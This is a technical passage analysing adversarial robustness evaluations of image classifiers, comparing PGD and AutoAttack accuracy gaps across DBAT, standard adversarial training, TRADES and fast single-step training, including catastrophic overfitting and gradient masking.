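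The SVHN results are less reassuring. Levi and Kontorovich report AutoAttack accuracy for the sum of the two probabilities on all their datasets, and this sum ranks the classes exactly as LogSumExp applied to the logits does. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 40.49% with the maximum to 36.00% with the sum. The sum may be a less robust merging rule there, or AutoAttack may miss adversarial examples against the maximum that the smoother objective helps it find, in which case 40.49% is too high. An evaluator could check by using the maximum to classify the adversarial examples made against the sum.

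Levi and Kontorovich also tested for masking with transferred examples, which an attacker makes on one network and tries on another. These don't depend on the gradients of the network under attack, so they should do unusually well if those gradients are misleading. Instead, they were less effective than direct PGD. Accuracy was 68.11% on examples from a separately trained DBAT network after 100 steps of PGD and 66.86% on examples from a network with standard adversarial training, compared with 54.91% under direct PGD. This argues against severe masking but can't rule out a moderate amount, because transferred examples are often weak.

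Levi and Kontorovich also do not specify which values they passed to AutoAttack. It expects logits, but DBAT's merging rule works on probabilities. Logarithms of the merged probabilities would work well, because they differ from the merged logits only by a constant, which does not affect AutoAttack's losses. The probabilities themselves would cause problems. For merged logits of 5, 3 and 1, the untargeted DLR loss is −0.5, and scaling the logits does not change it. Computed from the corresponding probabilities, the loss is −0.88. If all logits grow tenfold, this second loss is practically −1 and almost flat, so the vanishing gradients that DLR avoids would return. That would make AutoAttack weaker and DBAT's true gap even larger than 14.5 points.

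Levi and Kontorovich publish only the combined accuracy under AutoAttack. The most useful addition would be the accuracy under each of its four attacks. If APGD-CE alone reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 40%, the cause would be PGD's fixed step size, since both attacks follow the gradient of cross-entropy. If the drop came with APGD-T, targeting would be the likelier cause, since an untargeted margin loss left accuracy at 55%. If Square, which uses no gradients, caused much of the drop, that would suggest gradient masking. Other researchers have apparently not supplied these figures. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), which introduces a later defence with extra classes, lists 22 other training methods but not DBAT.

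## Standard adversarial training, with the same training attack and a small gap

The gap of about three points under standard adversarial training suggests that training on PGD examples alone doesn't make a network much weaker against AutoAttack. Levi and Kontorovich also tested five other defences that train on PGD examples without adversarial classes, so their tables provide a wider control for their explanation. On CIFAR-10, all six defences have much smaller gaps than DBAT.

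### How the control defences label adversarial examples

In standard adversarial training, the perturbed copy $x'$ of an image $x$ keeps the original label $y$, so the training loss is $\ell(x',y)$. A CIFAR-10 network therefore has ten outputs and needs no merging rule. Any attack that gives a wrong class the highest logit then changes the final prediction, so the objective mismatch that extra classes make possible cannot occur.

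The other five methods also keep the original classes, but each adds something to the training:

- TRADES penalises differences between the network's output probabilities for an image and for its perturbed copy.
- LBGAT trains a second network for natural accuracy and penalises differences between the two networks' logits.
- Generalist trains one network for natural accuracy and one for robustness, and combines their weights at intervals.
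- HAT uses what an ordinarily trained network has learned to keep natural accuracy high.
- UIAT pulls the output for an adversarial example towards the output for an "inverse" example, a nearby image that makes the correct class more likely.

### The gaps on three datasets

The table gives each method's PGD-AutoAttack gap in percentage points, with the two accuracies in brackets. It leaves out CAT, which also changes the labels.

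| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 2.94 (54.46 − 51.52) | 4.33 (28.45 − 24.12) | 4.20 (49.45 − 45.25) |
| TRADES | 2.48 (55.56 − 53.08) | 4.80 (29.70 − 24.90) | 4.63 (54.13 − 49.50) |
| LBGAT | 1.45 (54.31 − 52.86) | 5.51 (34.84 − 29.33) | 22.55 (63.38 − 40.83) |
| Generalist | 4.01 (56.92 − 52.91) | 5.53 (29.49 − 23.96) | 9.88 (55.29 − 45.41) |
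| HAT | 3.45 (52.30 − 48.85) | 4.58 (27.92 − 23.34) | 5.29 (57.35 − 52.06) |
| UIAT | 5.52 (54.63 − 49.11) | 5.08 (30.81 − 25.73) | 5.73 (58.18 − 52.45) |
| DBAT | 14.53 (54.61 − 40.08) | 9.05 (27.22 − 18.17) | 8.82 (49.31 − 40.49) |

On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training and DBAT have almost the same accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack made the standard network misclassify at least 5% of the images it had classified correctly under PGD, compared with at least 27% for the DBAT network.

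The contrast is weaker on CIFAR-100. The six control methods have gaps of 4.3 to 5.5 points there. Because their PGD accuracy is only about 30%, those gaps are 15% to 19% of the images they classified correctly under PGD. DBAT's share is 33%, about twice as large rather than five times.

DBAT's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from 200 steps, while the figures for standard training and LBGAT come from 100. Levi and Kontorovich also publish results for these three methods at matching step counts, which show that this difference is harmless. After 1,000 steps, the CIFAR-10 gap is 2.88 points for standard training, 1.40 for LBGAT and 14.17 for DBAT. After only 20 steps, the gaps are 4.76, 3.03 and 18.02. A short PGD run can therefore add about two points to a small gap, which matters when comparing figures from different papers. Levi and Kontorovich don't give step counts for Generalist, HAT and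 UIAT, so the gaps for those methods may be a little too large.

In the TRADES row, CIFAR-10 accuracy appears to rise from 55.56% after 200 steps of PGD to 56.43% after 1,000, although a longer attack should not do worse. Croce and Hein list 56.43% as the accuracy originally claimed for the published TRADES network, whose natural accuracy (84.92%) and AutoAttack accuracy (53.08%) also match the row. Levi and Kontorovich therefore probably used the published network and copied the 1,000-step figure. If so, they did not train the TRADES network under the same conditions as DBAT, but the network's gap is still a valid example of what PGD-type training can produce.

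### Large gaps on SVHN without adversarial classes

Two of the control methods, Generalist and LBGAT, have larger gaps than DBAT on SVHN. Generalist's gap is 9.88 points, or about 18% of the images it classified correctly under PGD, which is the same share as DBAT's. LBGAT's gap is 22.55 points, or 36% of the images it classified correctly under PGD, even though LBGAT has the smallest gap of all on CIFAR-10.

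PGD lowered LBGAT's accuracy on SVHN to 69.12% after 20 steps, 63.38% after 100, 61.91% after 200 and 60.13% after 1,000. The last 800 steps lowered it by 1.78 points, compared with 0.10 points for the standard network. LBGAT's loss surface is unusually slow for PGD to search, which suggests gradient masking. Running PGD for longer removes only part of the gap, since 19.3 points remain after 1,000 steps.

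Levi and Kontorovich do not explain this result. Their figures are averages over five training runs, without standard deviations, so the result could be a property of the method on SVHN, or one or two failed runs could have produced most of it. Each run's accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks would help settle which. Either way, a large gap can occur without adversarial classes.

### Where an ordinary gap comes from

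Croce and Hein tested the same published networks with PGD and with each part of AutoAttack, so we can work out how much of the gap comes from step size, loss, targeted search and the combination of attacks.

The table shows five CIFAR-10 networks. Mądry and colleagues published the first. The second comes from Engstrom and colleagues' software library for robust training, and the third from Rice, Wong and Kolter, who stopped standard adversarial training early to prevent overfitting. The fourth is the published TRADES network. The fifth uses feature scattering, a 2019 defence, and shows what a large gap looks like. It isn't part of the control because it makes its training examples differently. Both cross-entropy attacks ran for 100 steps with five restarts, and plain PGD used a fixed step of a quarter of the limit.

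| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD-T | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.83 | 44.56 | 44.28 | 44.04 | 0.79 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 51.90 | 51.52 | 49.32 | 49.25 | 2.65 |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 56.82 | 56.76 | 53.43 | 53.42 | 3.40 |
| TRADES | 55.24 | 55.08 | 53.10 | 53.08 | 2.16 |
| Feature scattering | 66.79 | 62.03 | 37.29 | 36.64 | 30.15 |

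For the first four networks, the automatic step size lowers accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Using all four attacks instead of APGD-T alone lowers it by at most 0.24 points. Most of the gap in the second, third and fourth networks comes from switching to APGD-T, which uses the DLR loss and tries nine target classes.

The targets matter more than the loss here. With the untargeted version of DLR, APGD left the Engstrom network at 52.65%, which is a weaker result than with cross-entropy. It did better than cross-entropy on the Rice network, at 55.72%, but still fell more than two points short of APGD-T. Across the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks that Croce and Hein tested, targeted DLR beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.)

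Targeted attacks help partly because the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its current probability. If the nearest adversarial example belongs to a class that starts with a low probability, an untargeted attack may never move towards it. An attack that targets that class keeps moving towards it even when another class has a higher probability.

Step size matters more when a defence makes gradients hard to follow. Croce and Hein also ran PGD with a fixed step of twice the perturbation limit, the size that APGD starts with. This weakened the attack slightly on the Rice network, where accuracy rose from 56.82% to 57.55%, but made it much stronger on feature scattering, where accuracy fell from 66.79% to 57.31%. They call PGD with such large steps an "informed random search" and suggest that it works better on defences like feature scattering because their loss surfaces don't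 suit ordinary gradient steps.

Across all 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, APGD lowered average accuracy by 0.84 points more than the best fixed-step PGD when both used cross-entropy, and by 1.94 points more when both used untargeted DLR. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to untargeted DLR had a larger effect, lowering the average by 4.37 points for PGD and 5.47 for APGD. But these averages mix ordinary networks with broken defences such as feature scattering, for which that change alone lowers accuracy by 13 points.

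MNIST is an exception to much of this. The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had 90.57% accuracy under both APGD-CE and APGD-T, but 88.56% under Square, which uses no gradients. Gradient masking can therefore cause part of even a small gap, so the size of a gap doesn't identify its cause.

### How the gap varies with training settings

The small gap in the control results doesn't depend on one group's choice of settings. Pang and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with standard adversarial training and tested them all with the same ten-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. Across six architectures, the gap ranged from 4.4 to 5.4 points. They also tried different optimisers and label smoothing, which trains a network towards less certain labels. The gap stayed between 4.1 and 5.6 points, even though the choice of optimiser alone changed PGD accuracy by seven points. These gaps are somewhat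 larger than Levi and Kontorovich's 2.94 points, as expected with a shorter PGD attack.

The gap did widen in one setting, where Pang and colleagues stopped the training attack early on some examples, so that the network learned from weaker perturbations for part of its training. In one version, natural accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%, and accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 53.58% to 53.22%. But AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.04%, which increased the gap from 5.1 to 7.2 points. This gives some support to the idea that training examples can teach a network to resist PGD better than it resists AutoAttack, but the effect is about two points, far less than DBAT's extra gap.

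### The re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and compared the results with the accuracies the original papers had claimed. (They tested defences that add randomness separately.) AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy for all but one network. For that network, its accuracy was 0.03 points higher than the original claim, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Thirteen networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30.

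The median loss was about 3.9 points, close to the ordinary gaps in the control. The original papers used different attacks, and some tested only a subset of the images, so not all of these losses are gaps between PGD and AutoAttack. They do show that a loss of a few points was normal in 2020 and that losses of more than ten points were common enough to have several possible causes.

Many of the networks with the worst results had high natural accuracy. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at the usual limit of 8/255, six had natural accuracy above 90%, and all six lost at least 15 points. DBAT's natural accuracy is 95%, so it might seem to belong with them. Perhaps methods that keep natural accuracy this high usually do so by resisting fewer perturbations, and PGD does not reveal this.

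### Strong networks from 2023 and later

A network can combine high natural accuracy with a small gap. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) reports tests of networks from 2023 that were adversarially trained on large numbers of artificially generated images. The largest CIFAR-10 network classified 93.26% of unperturbed images correctly. Its accuracy was 73.48% under untargeted APGD with cross-entropy and 70.73% under APGD-T, a gap of 2.75 points.

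These figures are useful because the RobustBench leaderboard lists accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack, but not accuracy under PGD. Untargeted APGD with cross-entropy is the closest available substitute for PGD, although it is slightly stronger. The limit is 8/255 for all four datasets in the table. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and network size | Natural accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | APGD-T | Cross-entropy minus APGD-T |
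|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 92.44 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.29 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 93.26 | 73.48 | 71.61 | 70.73 | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 72.58 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.81 | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-100, larger | 75.22 | 48.12 | 43.92 | 42.70 | 5.42 |
| SVHN | 95.56 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.02 | 4.25 |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.28 | 6.15 |

The differences are close to the standard-training gaps in Levi and Kontorovich's comparison, although these networks are far more robust. The difference on SVHN is only 4.25 points, so the dataset does not make a gap like LBGAT's inevitable.

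On datasets with more classes, the gap is larger and more of it comes from the attack's loss function. Switching from cross-entropy to untargeted DLR lowers accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and by more than four on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This fits the mild mismatch between maximizing cross-entropy and causing a misclassification, because with more wrong classes, an attack has more ways to lower the true class's probability without making any single wrong class overtake it. The larger gap on CIFAR-100 under standard adversarial training can therefore be explained without a special account of what the networks learned from PGD.

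Al-Najjar and Jelasity then found a way to get most of the benefit of targeted search from one untargeted run. Their best version of APGD starts with cross-entropy, takes a few steps away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, and uses untargeted DLR for the rest of the search. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, it left 70.74% accuracy, against 70.73% for APGD-T, and took about a seventh of the time. On the larger CIFAR-100 network, it left 42.88%, against 42.70%.

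For these networks, a PGD-type attack with a better loss and better first steps finds nearly as many adversarial examples as APGD-T. The plain cross-entropy attack missed some of these examples because it searched badly, and nothing suggests that they lie in a region PGD can't reach. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that AutoAttack finds a kind of point that PGD training never covers.

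Melis and colleagues found similarly small differences on RobustBench networks in 2025. On a small convolutional network, APGD-T added 2.6 points to the success rate of APGD-CE, and FAB and Square added nothing. On a vision transformer, APGD-T added 1.5 points and FAB another 0.1. Starting from a random point rather than the original image usually changed the final result by 0.1 points or less.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples on strong networks. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built combinations of attacks with an algorithm that starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They built one combination for L-infinity and one for L2, then ran them without further tuning on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The combinations matched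 or beat AutoAttack and another automatically built attack on all but one defence, and on 29 they gave the lowest accuracy known at the time. A small gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy therefore doesn't prove that either equals robust accuracy.

### What the control implies for DBAT

On CIFAR-10, the six control methods have an average gap of 3.3 points. If PGD training had the same effect on DBAT, it would account for about 3 of DBAT's 14.5 points and leave about 11 unexplained. On CIFAR-100, the control average is 5.0 points, which would leave only about 4 points of DBAT's gap unexplained. PGD training alone is therefore not enough to produce DBAT's gap, and some other feature of DBAT, such as its separate classes, must contribute.

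The control doesn't show which feature is responsible, because DBAT differs from standard adversarial training in more than its labels. It also trains on clean images, and it uses PGD with random target classes, whereas standard training uses untargeted PGD. A better experiment would keep DBAT's images and random targets but give the perturbed copies their original labels. Levi and Kontorovich did something similar when they trained a standard network on random-target examples, but they published only its natural and AutoAttack accuracy. Running PGD on that network would show how much of the 11 points comes from the random targets.

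## Training on single-step attacks, which can give robustness to that attack alone

A network trained on multi-step PGD usually scores a few percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Training on a single-step attack can instead produce a network that resists that attack and almost no others. This failure is the clearest evidence that a training attack can bias a defence, and researchers have observed much of how it happens.

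### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM is a single PGD step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, so it uses only the gradient at that image. If the gradient were the same throughout the perturbation set, this step would reach the highest loss in the set. The step becomes less reliable as the gradient varies more within the set.

FGSM is attractive for training because it takes little compute. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network in about 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD, using the same techniques to speed up both.

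Researchers already knew that single-step training could give very narrow robustness. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on a variant of FGSM that moves an image towards the class with the lowest logit. With changes of up to 16/255, the network's accuracy under this attack was 73.9%, compared with a natural accuracy of 77.6%. When the attack took 20 small steps towards the same class, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training.

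Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and they believed that the network had learned to use it. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label.

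*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when true labels aren't used, and offers a different explanation. After single-step training, the gradients at a clean image and at its perturbed copy can become negatively correlated. When that happens, a step meant to raise the loss lowers it. On this account, label leaking can occur without the network recognising anything.

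### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works for a while and then fails suddenly, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of FGSM and tested them with 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training attack | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
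| The same, with early stopping | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

A random starting point prevented the failure in these runs, but a larger step caused it again. Early stopping, which keeps the weights from just before the collapse, preserved some robustness but left natural accuracy much lower.

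In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed a network through the collapse, which came around the 23rd pass through the training images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been a good substitute for PGD's longer search.

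More frequent checkpoints show how fast this happens. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%. That attack starts at the original image and takes steps of 2/255, so it can't reach the edge of the perturbation set. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust.

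### How training can weaken its own attack

Training can lower its loss by making the training attack worse at finding inputs that fool the model, instead of making the model more robust. Training minimises $\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta,A(x,\theta),y)]$, where $A(x,\theta)$ is the point that the attack reaches. This point depends on the weights $\theta$ because the attack follows the network's gradients.

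Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible enough network can therefore reach the minimum in two ways. Its loss can be low throughout the perturbation set or, in what they called a degenerate solution, low at the FGSM point and much higher elsewhere.

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel value. Let $\delta$ be the change to that value in units of 1/255, with a limit of 8, and let $m(\delta)$ be the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit. The prediction is wrong when $m$ is positive, and with two classes the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{m})$. Suppose also that a curved network has $m=1-(\delta-3)^2/4$ and a straight one has $m=-1.25+0.1\delta$.

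| Change $\delta$ | Curved: margin | Curved: loss | Straight: margin | Straight: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | −1.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.14 | −1.05 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.31 | −0.95 | 0.33 |
| 8 (FGSM) | −5.25 | 0.005 | −0.45 | 0.49 |

In both networks, the loss at the original image rises with $\delta$, so FGSM steps to 8. For the straight network, this is the worst point in the set, and the prediction there is still correct, so the network is robust. For the curved network, FGSM steps past the peak at 3 to a point where the loss is lower than at the original image, as in label leaking. PGD with steps of 2 moves to 2, then to 4, then back to 2, and the curved network's prediction is wrong at both points. Yet the loss at the FGSM point is 0.005 for the curved network and 0.49 for the straight one, so the curved network looks much better by that measure.

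Real networks show the same pattern. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of a collapsed network tend to lie further from the limits than those of a healthy one. Tramèr and colleagues found that, on an ImageNet network adversarially trained by Kurakin and colleagues, the single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinary network of the same design. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average (0.17 against 0.10), so vanishing gradients do not explain why the attack was weaker.

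They also found that single-step examples made on the adversarially trained network gave an undefended network an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an ordinary network of the same design. Training had therefore weakened the attack as well as making the network resist it. Examples made on the undefended network gave the trained network an error rate of 36.3%, while attacking the trained network directly gave 26.6%. The transferred examples were more effective than the direct ones, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

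It is less clear why training moves towards the degenerate solution. The usual weight update treats the adversarial example as fixed, so it does not reward weakening FGSM. Even a full derivative would not, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Pan argues that the weights drift there because the training loss barely changes along the way, so nothing corrects the drift. He tested weights along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this path, while accuracy under ten-step PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value.

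The path may be less flat than those percentages suggest. Pan trained with heavy label smoothing, which leaves a loss of about 1.5 even for a perfect fit on ten classes, while uniform guessing has a loss of 2.3. A 7.5% change can be a substantial part of that range. Still, the collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the average, which is evidence against the idea that training had found a deeper minimum.

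If a network stays collapsed because the training attack is weak, training on a stronger attack should let it recover. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a test of this. Whenever FGSM training collapsed, the researchers trained on PGD examples for a few batches. The network recovered each time and finished with useful robustness, even though its FGSM examples never had a random start.

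### Is the problem a lack of variety?

Wong and colleagues explained this much as Levi and Kontorovich later did for DBAT. FGSM started from the original image changes almost every pixel value by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so the network might become robust only to changes of that size. A random start would then help because it spreads the training examples across the perturbation set.

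Andriushchenko and Flammarion modified ten-step PGD training by moving every finished PGD example to a corner of the perturbation set, where each pixel value is at one of its limits. The resulting networks had 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training. Training on corner examples alone was therefore enough to match ordinary PGD training, provided that the attack searched for the right corner.

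They also showed that FGSM does not need a random start. With early stopping, FGSM from the original image with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy, compared with 45.60% with a random start. They argue that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and that the gradient at the starting point predicts the loss better over short distances. In the one-pixel example, a step of 3 would have landed on the peak.

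These experiments weaken the general idea that a network trained on a narrow range of points must be vulnerable at other points, but they don't rule out that a collapsed network also recognises FGSM perturbations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the failure to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular output. They report patterns that distinguish the classes and work across images, which fits the original account of label leaking.

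*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that, after the collapse, the network had almost completely stopped using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. This loss may help to explain why robustness disappears, but it could be an effect of the weak attack rather than the cause of the collapse.

### Gradient alignment and noise

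Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far a single gradient can be trusted with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the limit. It is 1 when the gradient points the same way everywhere in the perturbation set and close to 0 when gradients at different points are unrelated. In the one-pixel example it is 1 for the straight network and 0.375 for the curved one. In their CIFAR-10 network it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

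The same drop occurred in a tiny network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies small amounts of noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, so that filter was largely responsible here. Attempts to find such filters in deep networks failed.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalises low gradient alignment. It makes FGSM training about three times slower. The table gives PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained and tested with the same limit, without early stopping.

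| Training attack | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43 | 9.92 |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76 | 29.80 |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04 | 33.24 |

A random start is much less dependable. It fails at the larger limit, and with longer training it can fail at the usual one. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the training images to the 70th. Stronger noise works better. N-FGSM starts from random changes that can exceed the limit and does not clip them. In Pan's comparison of fast methods, it had 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to GradAlign's 47.99%. FGSM with an ordinary random start averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of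 more than five points across runs.

Pan's remedy is to monitor accuracy under ten-step PGD during training and replace the weights with their running average when that accuracy drops by more than eight points. Combined with penalties on differences between clean and adversarial logits, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and no collapse in four runs. In one run, accuracy was 50.61% with the eight-point threshold but only 7.94% with a ten-point threshold, which triggered the reset one pass later.

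When single-step training doesn't collapse, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is ordinary. At the usual limit, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 42.80% accuracy under AutoAttack for FGSM with a random start and 44.54% for GradAlign, which are 2.3 and 3.0 points below the PGD results. Pan lists 50-step PGD accuracy for three of the strongest fast methods, with gaps of 4.2, 4.5 and 6.0 points. All these networks trained on a much narrower attack than DBAT, yet their gaps are less than half of DBAT's 14.5 points.

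Pan also compared which images different networks classify correctly under AutoAttack. The networks that had not collapsed largely agreed on which images were hard, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.386 for collapsed networks. The choice of training attack therefore seems to have little effect on a network's robustness unless training collapses.

### Whether training on several steps can fail in the same way

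Training with two-step PGD can also collapse. At a limit of 16/255, its average accuracy was 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs, so some runs collapsed and others didn't. On SVHN at 12/255, two-step training averaged 14.30%, again varying widely between runs, while ten-step training reached 38.32%. Adding GradAlign to two-step training raised the SVHN average to 31.26%, so the cause is probably the same as with FGSM.

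Step size helps explain the difference. Two-step PGD at 16/255 takes steps of 8/255, as large as the single FGSM step at the usual limit. Ten-step PGD at 16/255 takes steps of 3.2/255 and recomputes the gradient after each one, so a bend in the loss surface is much less likely to send it in the wrong direction. Training did not collapse with ten steps in any of these experiments. In Pan's comparison, the AutoAttack accuracy of standard multi-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 varied by only 0.08 points between runs.

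One of Pan's failed runs is more worrying because it kept a high accuracy under ten-step PGD on the images used for monitoring, although its robustness on the test images had disappeared. The run used his single-step method without the resets. He knows of no measurement on the monitoring images that would have detected the failure. The run shows that a ten-step PGD check during training can miss a collapse, but not that training on ten steps can cause one.

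### What carries over to ten-step PGD

The basic mechanism does not depend on the number of steps. Any attack that follows the network's gradients changes as the weights change, so training on ten-step PGD could also make the gradients less useful to that attack. DBAT may have this problem to some degree.

But DBAT doesn't fit the pattern of catastrophic overfitting well. FGSM is a far weaker search than the ten-step PGD used to train DBAT, and the collapse that follows FGSM training is obvious under ordinary PGD. In DBAT, even 1,000 steps of PGD miss much of what AutoAttack finds. DBAT also trains with steps of only 1/255, so its attack is unlikely to jump over peaks in the loss. Transferred examples were weaker than direct PGD against DBAT, whereas they were stronger than the direct attack against the single-step network that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

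Label leaking is harder to rule out, because DBAT puts clean and adversarial images in separate classes and so directly rewards the network for detecting the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished with iterative attacks and with attacks that did not use the true label, and DBAT's training attack takes several steps towards a random target. But their adversarial examples kept the original labels, so training did not reward the network for telling clean and perturbed images apart. DBAT's network might therefore learn to recognise PGD perturbations that are too varied to leak labels in ordinary training.

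## TRADES, where large gaps depend on the random seed

TRADES, one of the control methods, trains on a ten-step attack and usually has a gap of two or three points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, two TRADES runs that differ only in their random seed can have gaps of 4 and 18 points. The seed affects random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training images, but not the type of training attack, so the attack alone cannot explain why one gap is so much larger.

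### The loss and its training attack

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived TRADES by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images it gets wrong without perturbation. The boundary error is the share of images it gets right even though their perturbation sets contain an adversarial example. The published CIFAR-10 network has a natural accuracy of 84.92% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.08%, so its natural error is 15.08% and its boundary error is at least 31.84%.

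The training loss has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)=\sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x')}.$$

The cross-entropy term fits the clean images. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term penalises any change in the output probabilities within the perturbation set, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 44.68% to 50.64%, and natural accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%. They recommended values from 1 to 10 and used 1 and 6 in their main experiments. *SORA* (2026) still trains TRADES with $\beta=6$, and *Generalist++* (2025) includes it with $\beta=1$ as a baseline.

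The training attack is PGD with the KL term as its objective. It uses the network's output for the clean image instead of the true label. It can't start at the clean image because the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from a random change with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one intensity level on the 0-to-255 scale. They then take ten steps of 0.007 within a limit of 0.031, just under 8/255.

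This start makes the first step partly random. For a small change $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each pixel value. If the random start is $\eta$, the first gradient is therefore about $F\eta$. The first gradient of a cross-entropy attack from the clean image depends only on the image, the label and the network.

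### Two runs with the same settings

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained TRADES networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed. They call a run unstable when its accuracy is disproportionately higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. The table shows one regular and one unstable run on CIFAR-100.

| Run | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
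|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41 | 20.27 | 4.14 |
| Unstable | 28.72 | 10.42 | 18.30 |

The regular run's gap is close to those of the control methods on CIFAR-100. The unstable run scores 4.31 points higher than the regular run under PGD but 9.85 points lower under AutoAttack. A researcher who trained several networks and kept the one with the best PGD accuracy would therefore choose the less robust network.

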